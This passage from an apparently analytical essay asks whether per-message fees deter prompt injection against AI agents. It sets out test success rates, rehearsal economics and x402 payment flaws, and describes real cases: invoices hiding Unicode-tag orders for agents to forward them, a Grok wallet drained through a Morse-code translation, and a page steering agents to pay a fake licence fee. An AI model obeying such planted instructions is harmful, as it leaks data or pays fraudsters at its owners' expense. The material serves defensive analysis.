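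King Arthur's agent was persuaded once per 12,905 prompts, about a 27th as often as Freysa's. It may have been harder to persuade, or its cheaper prompts may have attracted less careful players. If Freysa's agent had been as resistant as King Arthur's, the break-even fee for its $47,316 prize would have been $3.67 instead of $98.

Stormrae planned several defences besides the price, including software to detect AI-written prompts and a trust score to identify Sybil-like activity and coordinated players. Evidently the company didn't expect the cost of credits to keep out automated attackers or people with several accounts.

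Some games pay the defender. In Nethermind's *Teeception* (2024), one person provides an agent and a bounty, and earns 20% of the fees attackers pay until someone breaks the agent. SUI Sentinel also pays defenders for each failed attack. At JailbreakMe's *Quick Start* stage, the platform supplied the prize money itself and planned to let companies set up tournaments to test their own agents.

Paying defenders is closer to a paid inbox in which the recipient keeps the fee. Suppose the defender pays a $1,000 bounty for each successful attempt, and each attempt costs the attacker $10. A defender who gets 20% of the fee earns $2 per failed attempt and profits if fewer than about one attempt in 500 succeeds. An attacker profits only if more than one in 100 succeeds. If the true rate is one in 200, both lose money, and attackers who care about profit will stop trying. A defender who kept the whole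 fee would profit at any rate below about one in 100, but only from attackers who overestimate their chances, because the defender loses whatever the attackers gain on average.

### From a game to a firm's inbox

The last message in the Freysa game cost about 900 times what MCI Mail charged for a short email, and it won. This shows that a fee of several hundred dollars doesn't make an agent safe when one successful attack pays $47,000. It is much harder to say how often a firm would face attackers this determined, because the game differed from an inbox in ways that mostly encouraged attacks.

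Players' fees funded the prize, so each failed attempt made the next one more valuable. A firm that charges strangers to read their messages doesn't have to increase the amount its agent can pay out. If the Freysa prize had been fixed at $3,000, the chance of winning that a player needed to break even would have risen from 1 in 300 at the start to about 1 in 7 by the last message, and most players would presumably have given up much earlier.

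Players also had reasons to write besides expected profit. The game was fun and widely discussed, and the winner became briefly famous under a username. Players had no reason to fear prosecution, because they were invited to take the money. A thief who empties a firm's account risks prison and may have to hide the proceeds, which makes success worth less. But a thief may pay the fee with a stolen card, while the players presumably spent their own money.

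The agent was also easier to attack than a firm's agent should be. It ran on a 2024 model, and its instructions were public. No spending limit or human check prevented it from sending its entire balance in one transfer. At the game's success rate of 1 in 482, a $1,000 limit on total payouts would have cut the break-even fee from $98 to about $2.

Nobody wrote to Freysa with an ordinary request, so the game can't show how many customers a fee would drive away. It also had no control group. A better experiment would randomly assign players to two identical agents with the same fixed prize and charge for messages to only one. It would record whether and when each agent paid out, since a fee could delay a theft by months without preventing it. The closest comparison is the organisers' switch from a $4,500 fee cap to a $20 one, but the size of the prize also changed, and by then players had seen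 a winning message.

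## How many attempts an injection needs in security tests

Only one of the 482 paid messages to the Freysa agent succeeded, which is too few successes to estimate a success rate reliably. Security testers don't pay per attempt, so they can make thousands and get a better estimate. The success rate they measure is the *p* in the break-even formula. For models released in 2026, it ranges from under 0.1% to over 90%, depending on the agent's task, its safeguards and especially the attacker.

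### What a test counts

A tester gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising an inbox, and plants text in something the agent will read while doing it. The text is meant to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for, such as forward private emails, and the attempt succeeds if the agent does it. For the browser tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a program checks whether this happened, and Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always comes across the planted text. Attackers who hide an injection on a web page can't be sure that the agent will read it, but those who write to a paid inbox can be almost sure, because the fee pays for the message to be read.

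Testers usually follow NIST's terminology, so the relevant figures for the firm's invoice agent are the ones they publish as indirect.

The same test can produce a low success rate per attempt and a much higher one per scenario. The contest organiser Gray Swan also sells an automated attacker called Shade, which makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, or 8,000 in total. With extra detectors switched on, 2.05% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but it got through at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same 2.05% chance of success, Shade would have got through in about 39 scenarios, so the successes must have been concentrated in the weaker scenarios.

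### Why later attempts are worth less

The table below shows how an attacker's chance of success grows over repeated attempts against an older model, Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt. The second row assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. The third uses the uneven distribution of Feng and colleagues, with their α of 0.4 and β adjusted to match the first-attempt rate.

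| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |
| Equal chances | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| Uneven chances | 4.7% | 28% | 65% |

The uneven version is much closer after 100 attempts. An attacker who hadn't yet succeeded had about a 4% chance per attempt over the first ten and an average of about 0.65% over the next ninety. If a success is worth $1,000, the break-even fee falls from around $40 per message for the first ten to $6.50 for the rest. A $10 fee wouldn't have deterred the first ten attempts, which got through in a third of cases, but an attacker who had failed ten times would have expected to lose money on another ninety.

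The attacker might do better to move on to another target. At these rates, sending 100 messages to one inbox has a 63% chance of hijacking one agent, while sending one message to each of 100 similar inboxes would hijack 4.7 agents on average for the same total fee. A charge per message therefore discourages repeated attempts against one firm more than single attempts against many. Anthropic makes a related point about free email, where an attacker can send the same injection to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim.

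### Rates for current models

Gray Swan built its indirect injection benchmark from attacks that people submitted in its public competitions. It has 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. Gray Swan picked these attacks because they had worked on several models. The Claude models in the table had no protection specifically against injection.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
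| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Injections succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and 24% to 53% of the time against most others.

These averages combine settings with very different results. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% of the time in coding and never when it called tools directly. An agent that reads invoices and pays them through software tools is in the safest of these settings, but it is in the least safe one if it has to click through a supplier's website.

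Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant. The Opus 5 row is therefore a cautious estimate for Opus 5.5.

OpenAI's models do much better against attacks typed into the chat than against attacks in material the agent reads, such as an email from a stranger. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of typed attacks and 3.77% of attacks in material it read, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI reported failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). If the tests were the same, OpenAI cut the second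 rate by about a quarter in two months.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, covers newer flagship models. It plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.4% of cases, Gemini 4 Argon in 4.3%, GPT-6 Astra in 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 in 10.0%. The average success rate across the original 21 models was 34.9%, and the rate against Grok 4.5 was 91.4%. The margins of error for the four flagships are about two to four percentage points, so the order of Astra and Fable could easily be reversed.

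PromptArmor gives these results for *k* = 5. If *k* is the number of attempts, as in Gray Swan's benchmark, 10.0% corresponds to about 2% per attempt. Attacks on Opus 5 also succeeded 10.0% of the time here, but only 4.8% of the time in Gray Swan's benchmark after three times as many attempts. PromptArmor advertises its benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models, so it had a reason to choose attacks that work, as a criminal would.

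### A stronger attacker changes the rate

Gray Swan also trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran both versions on the same models and the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The detectors, which Anthropic calls probes, inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Model | Successful attempts, earlier attacker | Successful attempts, stronger attacker | Scenarios broken by the stronger attacker |
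|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 with detectors | 2.05% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with detectors | 0.39% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 with detectors | 0.09% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

For Opus 5 without detectors, the stronger attacker's success rate was 34 times the earlier attacker's 2.68%, and the break-even fee would rise by the same factor. A firm that had set its fee using the earlier rate would have set it far too low. At a $1 fee, the stronger attacker would spend $200 on 200 attempts and get through in nine scenarios out of ten against Fable 5.1 with detectors.

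Anthropic considers this test unrealistically favourable to the attacker. Gray Swan optimised Shade on the same scenarios it then attacked, while a criminal usually doesn't know how a firm has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. These are good reasons to expect lower rates in practice. But most published tests are too favourable to the defender. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on injection attacks used automated search, while researchers still tested defences mainly against fixed templates, which gives a "false sense of security". OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) likewise reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, to find weaknesses that those tests miss.

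Much of Fable 5.1's vulnerability to injection in coding tests came from an older model. When a filter detects a possible cybersecurity risk in a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5.1. With the stronger attacker and no detectors, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests and accounted for every successful attack, while Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests without one. A firm that pays for a robust new model may therefore have an older one reading some of its messages.

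Better detectors can greatly reduce the success rate of attacks. In an earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured a success rate of 8.0% against the model alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic's current browser agent combines detectors with a second check that can block dangerous actions. With both on, none of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded.

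That run of 1,100 failures doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.27%, a run that long would still happen about one time in 20, assuming independent attempts. For an attacker with $50,000 to gain, a 0.27% chance of success makes each message worth $135 on average.

The setting in which an agent is most vulnerable also changes. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that injections against Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model worked through a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. By September, Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 working through a screen was 0.07%, and coding had become the weaker setting in Shade's tests, but screen use was still the weakest in Gray Swan's benchmark. The tests and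 attackers changed as well as the models, so a firm can't tell from one published average which of its agent's tasks is most exposed, and an estimate from February may be badly wrong by autumn.

### Competitions and real email agents

Public competitions, such as the one Dziemian and colleagues ran, pay attackers for results, and the attackers aren't committed to any one method. They probably represent the range of real attackers better than a single program does, though they have permission and face no risk of arrest.

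Models that were attacked in a competition tend to score worse on a benchmark built from it than models that weren't, because participants tailor many of their attacks to the model they are targeting. Anthropic reports benchmark results only for models that weren't in the competition, which makes the comparison between companies fairer. But this means the 0.1% for Fable 5.1 measures attacks written for other models, and an attacker who works on Fable 5.1 itself should expect a higher success rate.

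*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports the test most similar to the firm's inbox. The attacker knows only the victim's email address and can only send emails. In 480 controlled trials across four software frameworks for building agents, generic injections succeeded between 4.58% and 8.13% of the time. Attacks designed for email agents succeeded in 353 trials, or 73.54%.

The researchers then tested 63 email applications that people use, with six language models and ten email services. They hijacked all 63, and the first success took 1.84 to 1.89 attempts on average. At $1 per message, each hijacking would have cost less than $2 on average. The researchers reported the problem to 67 vendors, and 22 formally acknowledged it.

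Not every hijacking in this study would make the attacker money. The harms ranged from sending private emails to an outsider to giving the agent's owner a misleading answer. The models are also older than those in the tables above, and a newer one might resist better. Still, tailoring the attack to email produced the gap between 8% and 74% on the same kinds of agent. Most general-purpose defences failed to stop the tailored attacks, but a prototype that checked the state of the mailbox before the agent acted blocked them effectively, at no cost to honest senders.

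### What the rates imply for a fee

The table multiplies five of these rates by two possible gains and ignores the attacker's other costs. It counts every success as earning the full gain, which is generous to the attacker, because an injection that makes an agent leak a file may not make it send a payment.

| Test | Success rate per attempt | Break-even fee, $1,000 gain | Break-even fee, $50,000 gain |
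|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | $1 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect tests | 2.87% | $29 | $1,435 |
| Email agents, weakest generic attack | 4.58% | $46 | $2,290 |
| Fable 5.1 with detectors, stronger Shade | 12.80% | $128 | $6,400 |
| Email agents, tailored attack | 73.54% | $735 | $36,770 |

Only the top left figure is a fee that many customers might pay. It assumes that the firm uses one of the most robust models, that an attacker can take at most $1,000, and that the attacker is no better than those who contributed to the benchmark. If any of these assumptions fails, the break-even fee rises well beyond what someone would pay to ask about a delivery.

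If *p* falls tenfold, so does the break-even fee. For example, if OpenAI cut the attack success rate against GPT-6 Sol from 2.87% to 0.287%, the fee needed to deter an attacker with $1,000 to gain would drop from about $29 to $2.87. Combining a fee with a more robust model also multiplies their effects on the cost of an attack. At $1 per message and a 2.87% success rate, an attacker with equal chances on every attempt pays an average of $35 in fees per success. Either raising the fee to $10 or cutting the success rate tenfold increases that to about $350, and doing both increases it to about $3,500.

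The firm can check its fee but can only estimate *p*. The two rows for Fable 5.1 differ by a factor of 128, partly because coding is a different task and partly because the attacker was better. With that much uncertainty, the fee will be either far too low for some attackers or far too high for most customers.

### Rehearsing outside the inbox

The $3,500 calculation also assumes that the attacker tests every attempt in the paid inbox. An attacker can instead test injections on another copy of the model and pay the fee only for the final message.

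Rehearsing an attack costs little even on the most expensive models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If one attempt uses 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, it costs six cents, so 1,000 attempts cost $60. If one attempt in 1,000 works, an attacker would spend $60 on average to find a successful injection. At the low end of what Dziemian and colleagues found, that injection would work again half the time.

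| | Average cost of one success, $1 fee | Average cost of one success, $10 fee |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts in the paid inbox | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Rehearsal first, replay works half the time | $62 | $80 |
| Rehearsal first, replay works once in 20 times | $80 | $260 |

If the attacker rehearses on a good copy, the tenfold increase in the fee raises the cost of the attack by less than a third. The last row covers the case where the firm's private instructions and filters differ from those in the attacker's copy. Even then, rehearsal cuts the attacker's cost by more than 90% at a $1 fee and more than 97% at a $10 fee.

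Anthropic's tests rely on this kind of transfer. Gray Swan trained the earlier Shade attacker against older Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the latest ones. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1. The browser attacks came from work on Claude Opus 4.7. When the models had no safeguards, these attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1, 6.04% against Fable 5 and 0.28% against Sonnet 5.

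The browser results also suggest how quickly such attacks go out of date. Opus 4.8 stood in for Fable 5.1 in 11% of attempts, and about 20 of those 120 or so attempts (roughly 17%) succeeded. Fable 5.1 handled about 920 attempts itself, of which eight (0.9%) succeeded. The comparison isn't clean, because the filter sent Opus 4.8 requests that looked risky rather than a random sample. But if the difference is mostly due to the models, an attack prepared on one model may still work well on its immediate successor and much less often a generation later. A firm that upgrades promptly could make an attacker pay for the search again, though at six cents per attempt that would cost little.

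The attacker doesn't always need to rehearse on the target's model, since injections that beat Opus 4.5 in the competition often worked on weaker models too. Injections probably transfer less well from an easy model to a hard one, because otherwise the benchmark rates for Fable 5.1 would be higher. If the attacker rehearses on a privately run open model, no company can notice and close the account. Of the 14 automated methods that Wang and colleagues reviewed, six need access to a model's internal workings, which an open model provides, and the other eight need only its responses.

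Attackers can rehearse most easily when the firm uses an off-the-shelf agent. If the vendor offers a free trial, an attacker can open an account, connect it to a spare mailbox and send test emails to an agent with the same model, standard instructions and detectors as the target's. The firm can't charge for emails sent to that mailbox, but the vendor could charge for trials or look for accounts that receive one suspicious email after another.

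## Attacks on deployed agents and the reach of a fee

Security tests measure what an attacker could do to an agent. In 2026, researchers also began to report attempted attacks on agents in everyday use, though most of these reports include no confirmed loss.

### An invoice with a hidden order

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for about $88,000 that the email security company Sublime Security saw on 22 October 2026. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and posed as messages from a founder or chief executive of the recipient's company. They included a made-up email thread and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire.

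They also contained text ordering AI agents to forward the email and its PDF to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the target company. The attackers made this text tiny and white, and wrote it in Unicode tag characters, which correspond one for one to ordinary letters but aren't displayed by mail programs. The agent didn't need access to any money, because an invoice that arrives from the financial controller's mailbox may look approved to whoever pays the bills.

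Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and others flagged the injection and recommended reporting it. Trent doesn't report that any company paid.

The break-even fee depends on the chance that the attacker gets paid, which is lower than the chance that the agent obeys. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, injections embedded in ordinary content succeeded 3.4% of the time. If agents forwarded the invoice at that rate, and accounts payable then paid one forwarded invoice in 34, about one email in 1,000 would lead to a payment. The break-even fee would be $88, or $79 if the company took the discount. At a $1 fee, the attacker would need only one payment per 88,000 emails to break even. The visible invoice could also fool the controller without the agent's help, which would raise the break-even fee.

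Microsoft (2026) detected a similar fraud on a much larger scale, aimed at people rather than agents. Between 3 and 5 August, attackers sent more than a million emails in which a chief executive appeared to approve an invoice of nearly $50,000. The emails named the recipient's company and its executive, and the template had signs of AI-generated code. The attackers sent as many emails as a spam campaign, but each success could bring in as much as a targeted attack. A fee of one cent per email would have cost them about $10,000, or about a fifth of a single payment. A fee of one dollar would have cost them over $1 million, and they would have needed more than 20 payments to break even. Microsoft doesn't say how many companies paid, so it is unclear whether either fee would have stopped the campaign.

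Hidden instructions to email agents seem to be fairly new. In June, Scholten and Filar's *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (2026) reported that almost all the injections Sublime Security was seeing tried to make AI security tools classify a harmful email as safe. The company's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls those attacks "indirect" and uses "direct" for attempts to make an agent do something. Both kinds arrive in an email from the attacker, so a fee could apply to both.

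### Small payments and one large theft

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a web page that posed as documentation for a Python library. Its author had filled it with search terms so that agents looking for help with an error would find it. Hidden text presented a $3 developer licence as the solution and gave directions for paying by card or in cryptocurrency. Visitors who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake key.

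Zscaler, a security company, built a test agent with payment tools and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. Four paid, two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models, and all four are now old. The attacker's wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than the page requested, so they may have come from an earlier fraud. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a machine-written OECD summary, mentions financial losses, but Zscaler confirmed none.

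If about 15% of visiting agents paid $3, as in the test, the page would earn about 46 cents per visit. A $1 fee per visit would make the attack unprofitable, but agents come to the page by themselves and nobody can charge its author for each visit. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects the attackers ask for $1 to $5 to stay within agents' spending limits. These limits keep each owner's loss small, but the attacker can still collect from many owners.

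Criminals can also buy tools for writing injections. According to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, subscriptions start at about $150 a month, and the tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. One $88,000 payment would cover a subscription at that price for almost 49 years. Underhill (2026) dates these findings to July 2026 in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* and notes that Proofpoint had not established that criminals were using the techniques widely. Proofpoint suspects that most criminals have little reason to change their methods while tricking people still works well.

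The one confirmed theft in this group began with a public post. Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, answers questions on the social network X, and Bankrbot is a bot that carries out cryptocurrency orders posted there. In May 2026 someone gave Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token, which helped unlock its transfer tools, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The same user then asked Grok to translate a message from Morse code and pass it to Bankrbot, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. The translation was an order to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens, and Bankrbot obeyed it. Estimates of the tokens' value range from $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr says it has recovered about 80% of the funds, and the rest is in dispute.

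If Bankrbot had charged strangers, the thief still wouldn't have paid, because the order came from Grok's account, which controlled the wallet. The thief would have had to pay if Grok had charged for questions. But with $150,000 at stake, even a 1 in 1,000 chance of success was worth $150 per question, and the thief had already been willing to give away a membership token.

### Which inputs have a sender to charge

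The firm with the invoice agent could charge for some of the routes into its agent but not for others.

| Input | Whom the firm could charge |
|---|---|
| Email or calendar invitation from a stranger | The sender |
| Email from a known contact's hijacked account | Nobody, if known contacts write for free |
| Text in the description of a bank transfer | The sender, who has already paid something |
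| Document | The sender if it comes as an attachment, nobody if the agent downloads it |
| Web page | Nobody |
| Advertisement on a web page | Nobody, though the advertiser pays the advertising network |
| Result from a tool | Nobody, and the agent may be paying for the result |

Even for strangers' messages, the fee has to cover every route into the mailbox. Proofpoint found one criminal tool that writes injections into meeting agendas. Some calendars add invitations before the recipient accepts them, and an agent that summarises the day's meetings will read the agenda. A firm that charges for email but not for invitations leaves this route open.

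Free access for known contacts is a bigger gap. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a message that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. It was sent from a public-sector domain, had a good spam score and appeared to come from the recipient's own mailbox. Hidden text could make an AI assistant present the message as urgent, and a password-protected attachment was included for the human reader. An inbox that doesn't charge colleagues might well have let this message in for free.

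The message may have come from a hijacked account or only imitated one, and Barracuda doesn't say which. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* includes both methods in its description of business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals redirect a company's payments. Checks on an email's origin can expose an imitation, but they pass a message sent from the real account. If a firm exempts 300 contacts from the fee, and thieves take over 1% of such accounts each year, it should expect three hijacked contacts a year. The firm could charge known contacts too, but a dollar would hardly deter a thief who controls the printing company's mailbox. Phoning the printer to confirm its new bank details would be a better defence.

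Documents can come from people the firm would rather not charge. Barracuda's examples include a job application with hidden text that tells a screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. The applicant is easy to identify and could pay a fee, but any fee that deters a cheat would probably deter an honest applicant too, because both stand to gain the same job.

Another case involved bank transfers, where sending a message already costs money. Blue41, a company that monitors AI agents, tested a European bank's AI assistant by sending one of the bank's customers €0.02 with a prompt injection in the transfer's description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a false request to log in again. This was a controlled demonstration, and Blue41 confirmed that the bank's changes fixed the weakness.

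The customer received the money, as in a paid inbox where the recipient keeps the fee. Two cents is roughly 2,500 times what Storm's pharmacy campaign earned per email, so charging that much would have ended that campaign. But an attacker who expects to take €500 from one customer in 1,000 earns an average of 50 cents per transfer, 25 times the price. The bank also had injection filters, but they missed a carefully worded description because it looked like ordinary transaction data.

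On the web, the closest thing to a charge is the price of an advertisement. Proofpoint reports plans to place injections in adverts, for example in an image's text description, which few human visitors see. It also mentions a scam page where Unit 42, another security group, found hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advert. An advertising network that charged suspicious advertisers more, as Meta does, would make both attacks more expensive. But the firm whose agent reads the page cannot influence that price and receives none of the money.

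### Agents looking for paid work

The mail from iLands is a much better case for a small charge. iLands is a platform where people set up AI agents that try to earn money, which the agents can use to pay for the computing they run on. In September 2026, these agents flooded the inboxes of journalists, lawyers and academics. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists some of their offers, which included fact-checking an article for $20, describing surveillance footage and explaining what an AI agent is. Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness at New York University, received roughly 40 of these emails in a week, most of them asking for a donation or paid work.

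At a fee of ten cents per message, an agent selling a $20 fact-check would need one buyer per 200 emails to cover the fees. Few agents are likely to have sold that often, since a common subject of the emails was agents not making any money. One agent offered journalists a story about how "almost nobody's buying". If all 40 senders had paid, Sebo would have collected about $4, but most of them probably couldn't have afforded to write.

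A quota per sender would have been less useful. Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, said the company had found no central instruction or human coordination behind the emails to Sebo. Many agents had apparently picked Sebo independently, and a rule that allows each new sender one free message would have let all of them write.

But these people use ordinary email, and a journalist who refused unpaid messages from strangers would lose sources along with the spam. The platform is better placed to charge, because it knows which agents send email and could bill them for each message without changing the recipients' inboxes. Tang instead added an unsubscribe link and said that iLands was considering rate limits and ways to stop several agents from sending the same person similar emails. A platform charge would also work only on iLands, so an agent's owner could avoid it by moving the agent elsewhere.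 The owner could also stay and keep topping up the agent's account in the hope of a sale.

### How an agent pays to leave a message

Ben Milne runs a small paid inbox for agents on a personal website. It uses x402, the payment standard behind the service ratings discussed earlier, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released in May 2025. Web servers answer each request with a numerical code, such as 404 for a missing page, and x402 takes its name from code 402, "Payment Required", which had hardly any use before. A payment to Milne's inbox works as follows:

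1. The agent sends a request to the contact address without a payment.
2. The site replies with code 402, a price, the currencies it accepts and a list of the fields that a message must contain.
3. The agent signs a permit for a transfer of that amount from its wallet, and sends it to the site with the message.
4. The site asks a facilitator, a company that processes x402 payments, to check the signature.
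5. If the signature is valid, the facilitator carries out the transfer on a blockchain and pays the network's transaction charge, known as gas.
6. The site stores the message and sends the agent a receipt.

With x402, an agent can pay a site without having an account there, and nobody has to type in a card number. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) lists similar, competing protocols from Google, from Visa, and from Stripe with Tempo Labs.

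Milne advertises a price of $1, meant to make spam uneconomical but be trivial for a legitimate agent. The messages Milne reports from 13 June 2026 cost only ten cents each, about the same as a message through AIBTC's inbox at $100,000 per bitcoin. Milne had received seven messages, and two of the four payments listed came from a sender called "e2e-test-agent". These messages are too few, and some are tests, so they can't yet provide evidence about demand or abuse.

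Milne's messages go into a database, and Milne reads them in an admin panel. "A message shouldn't be able to do anything except be a message," Milne writes. This design protects against injection far better than the dollar fee does, because no agent with tools is there to act on hidden instructions. If Milne asked an agent to read and handle the messages, the fee would be the main remaining protection against a stranger misusing the agent's tools. People can also message Milne for free on LinkedIn and X, so an attacker can avoid the fee.

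No study seems to have compared injection attempts on the same agent before and after its owner introduced a fee. Milne's inbox and the Freysa game charged from the start, so neither has a free period to compare. Email security companies already detect and count injections, so they could make the comparison fairly easily if some of their customers began charging strangers.

### What x402's payment counts measure

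Supporters of agent payments often cite the hundreds of millions of x402 transactions as evidence that agents have begun to buy things on their own. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million in total, on the Base blockchain over 280 days up to June 2026. The researchers traced who had funded each wallet and where the money went next.

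In 21.2% of the payments, the payer and the recipient were the same wallet, or the money circulated within a closed group of wallets. Ling and colleagues call these payments fictitious. Another 63.8% were between wallets with a common source of funds or suspiciously similar addresses. Some of these could be a company's internal bookkeeping for its customers, but they aren't evidence of independent demand either. Only 15% went to a recipient with no detected link to the payer.

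Inflating the payment count costs almost nothing. Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $355,583 in gas, or a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators pay for the gas. The money sent can go back to the wallet it came from. Fictitious payments made up 54% of the total value, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service listed in x402's main directory.

The directory contained 25,163 offers on Base but only 811 payment recipients, because two sites had generated more than three quarters of the listings. Of those recipients, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10.

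Estimates also depend heavily on what is counted. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted only 432,913 x402 payments on Base, worth $130,171, and attributed most of that value to circular transfers on a single day.

A long record of payments is therefore poor evidence that a sender to a paid inbox is trustworthy. Someone can create a thousand wallets, have them pay one another for months and then present each one as an experienced customer. The 66 million payments that Ramji and colleagues studied cover some of the same months, so they may include many such transfers, though the rating method was designed to resist them.

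### Messages that get in without paying

A fee does not deter anyone who can avoid paying it. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, found several ways to get a service for free. They made more than 25,000 payment requests on test systems and checked their findings on four live services.

The simplest attack is to reuse a payment. A server should record each payment before it provides anything, and reject later requests that reuse it. Some servers don't, and on a live service one payment bought access 248 times. If the firm's inbox had this flaw, using a $1 payment that many times would reduce the fee to 0.4 cents per message. That is less than the 0.6 cents that Storm's pharmacy campaign might have earned per delivered email, so even ordinary spam could become profitable. Hashcash's list of used stamps was designed to prevent such reuse.

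A customer can also get a service without paying because the facilitator checks a signature almost instantly, while the transfer takes longer to become final on the blockchain. If the server provides the service after the check and the transfer then fails, the customer has paid nothing. This happened in up to 5.18% of requests in tests with honest facilitators, and a dishonest facilitator could make it happen every time. To reduce this risk, a server can wait until the blockchain has added several more blocks after the payment. Li and colleagues prove that, with an honest facilitator, the risk is then no greater than the chance that the blockchain discards that many blocks. On many blockchains, this chance falls exponentially as the number of blocks grows.

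Honest senders can also lose money. In one attack, an outsider who sees a signed permit submits it before the facilitator does. The sender's money goes through, but the server doesn't recognise the payment and demands it again. A customer whose agent was attacked this way would pay a dollar for a message that wasn't delivered.

These flaws don't seem rare. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) tested working facilitators against eight security rules and found widespread violations. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* sets out five conditions a sound x402 system should meet, including that each authorisation works only once and only for its intended purchase. Developers can fix most of these problems with careful programming, much as operators of older payment systems did.

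Until they do, bulk senders benefit most, since a targeted attacker would have paid the $1 fee anyway.

### Agents that carry money

Paid inboxes also require honest senders to give their agents wallets, which makes those agents targets for theft. The $3 licence and the theft from Grok's wallet both depended on an agent that could pay without a person's approval.

Anyone who runs a website can reply to a request with code 402, a price and their own wallet's address. A thief could set up a fake contact page for a well-known company and collect a dollar from each agent that tries to write to the company. The fee would look normal, and the victims might never find out why they got no answer.

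Directories of paid services could help the thief find victims. Li and colleagues tested how agents choose between services in an x402-style directory. A single listing with a carefully written description received 71.8% of the choices, and in another test five fake listings together received 60.2%. The thief can attract agents this way with advertising alone, without a prompt injection.

A separate wallet with a small balance would limit the damage. The agent can't pay an $88,000 invoice from a wallet that holds $20, however convincing the email is. But a thief could still take a dollar each from many agents, and as more firms charge for messages, more agents will have a reason to carry a few dollars.

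### Inputs that run up the computing bill

An attacker can cost the firm money by making its agent waste computing that the firm pays for. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) study such attacks in *Persistent Billable State*. They assume that the attacker controls the responses from an online service that the agent already uses, such as a document search. The service returns a plausible page with a lot of padding and a request to fetch the next page.

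The padding is expensive because the model may process it again on every later call. If the conversation starts with *P* tokens and each result adds *T*, then *N* calls process a total of

*NP* + *N*(*N* − 1)*T*/2

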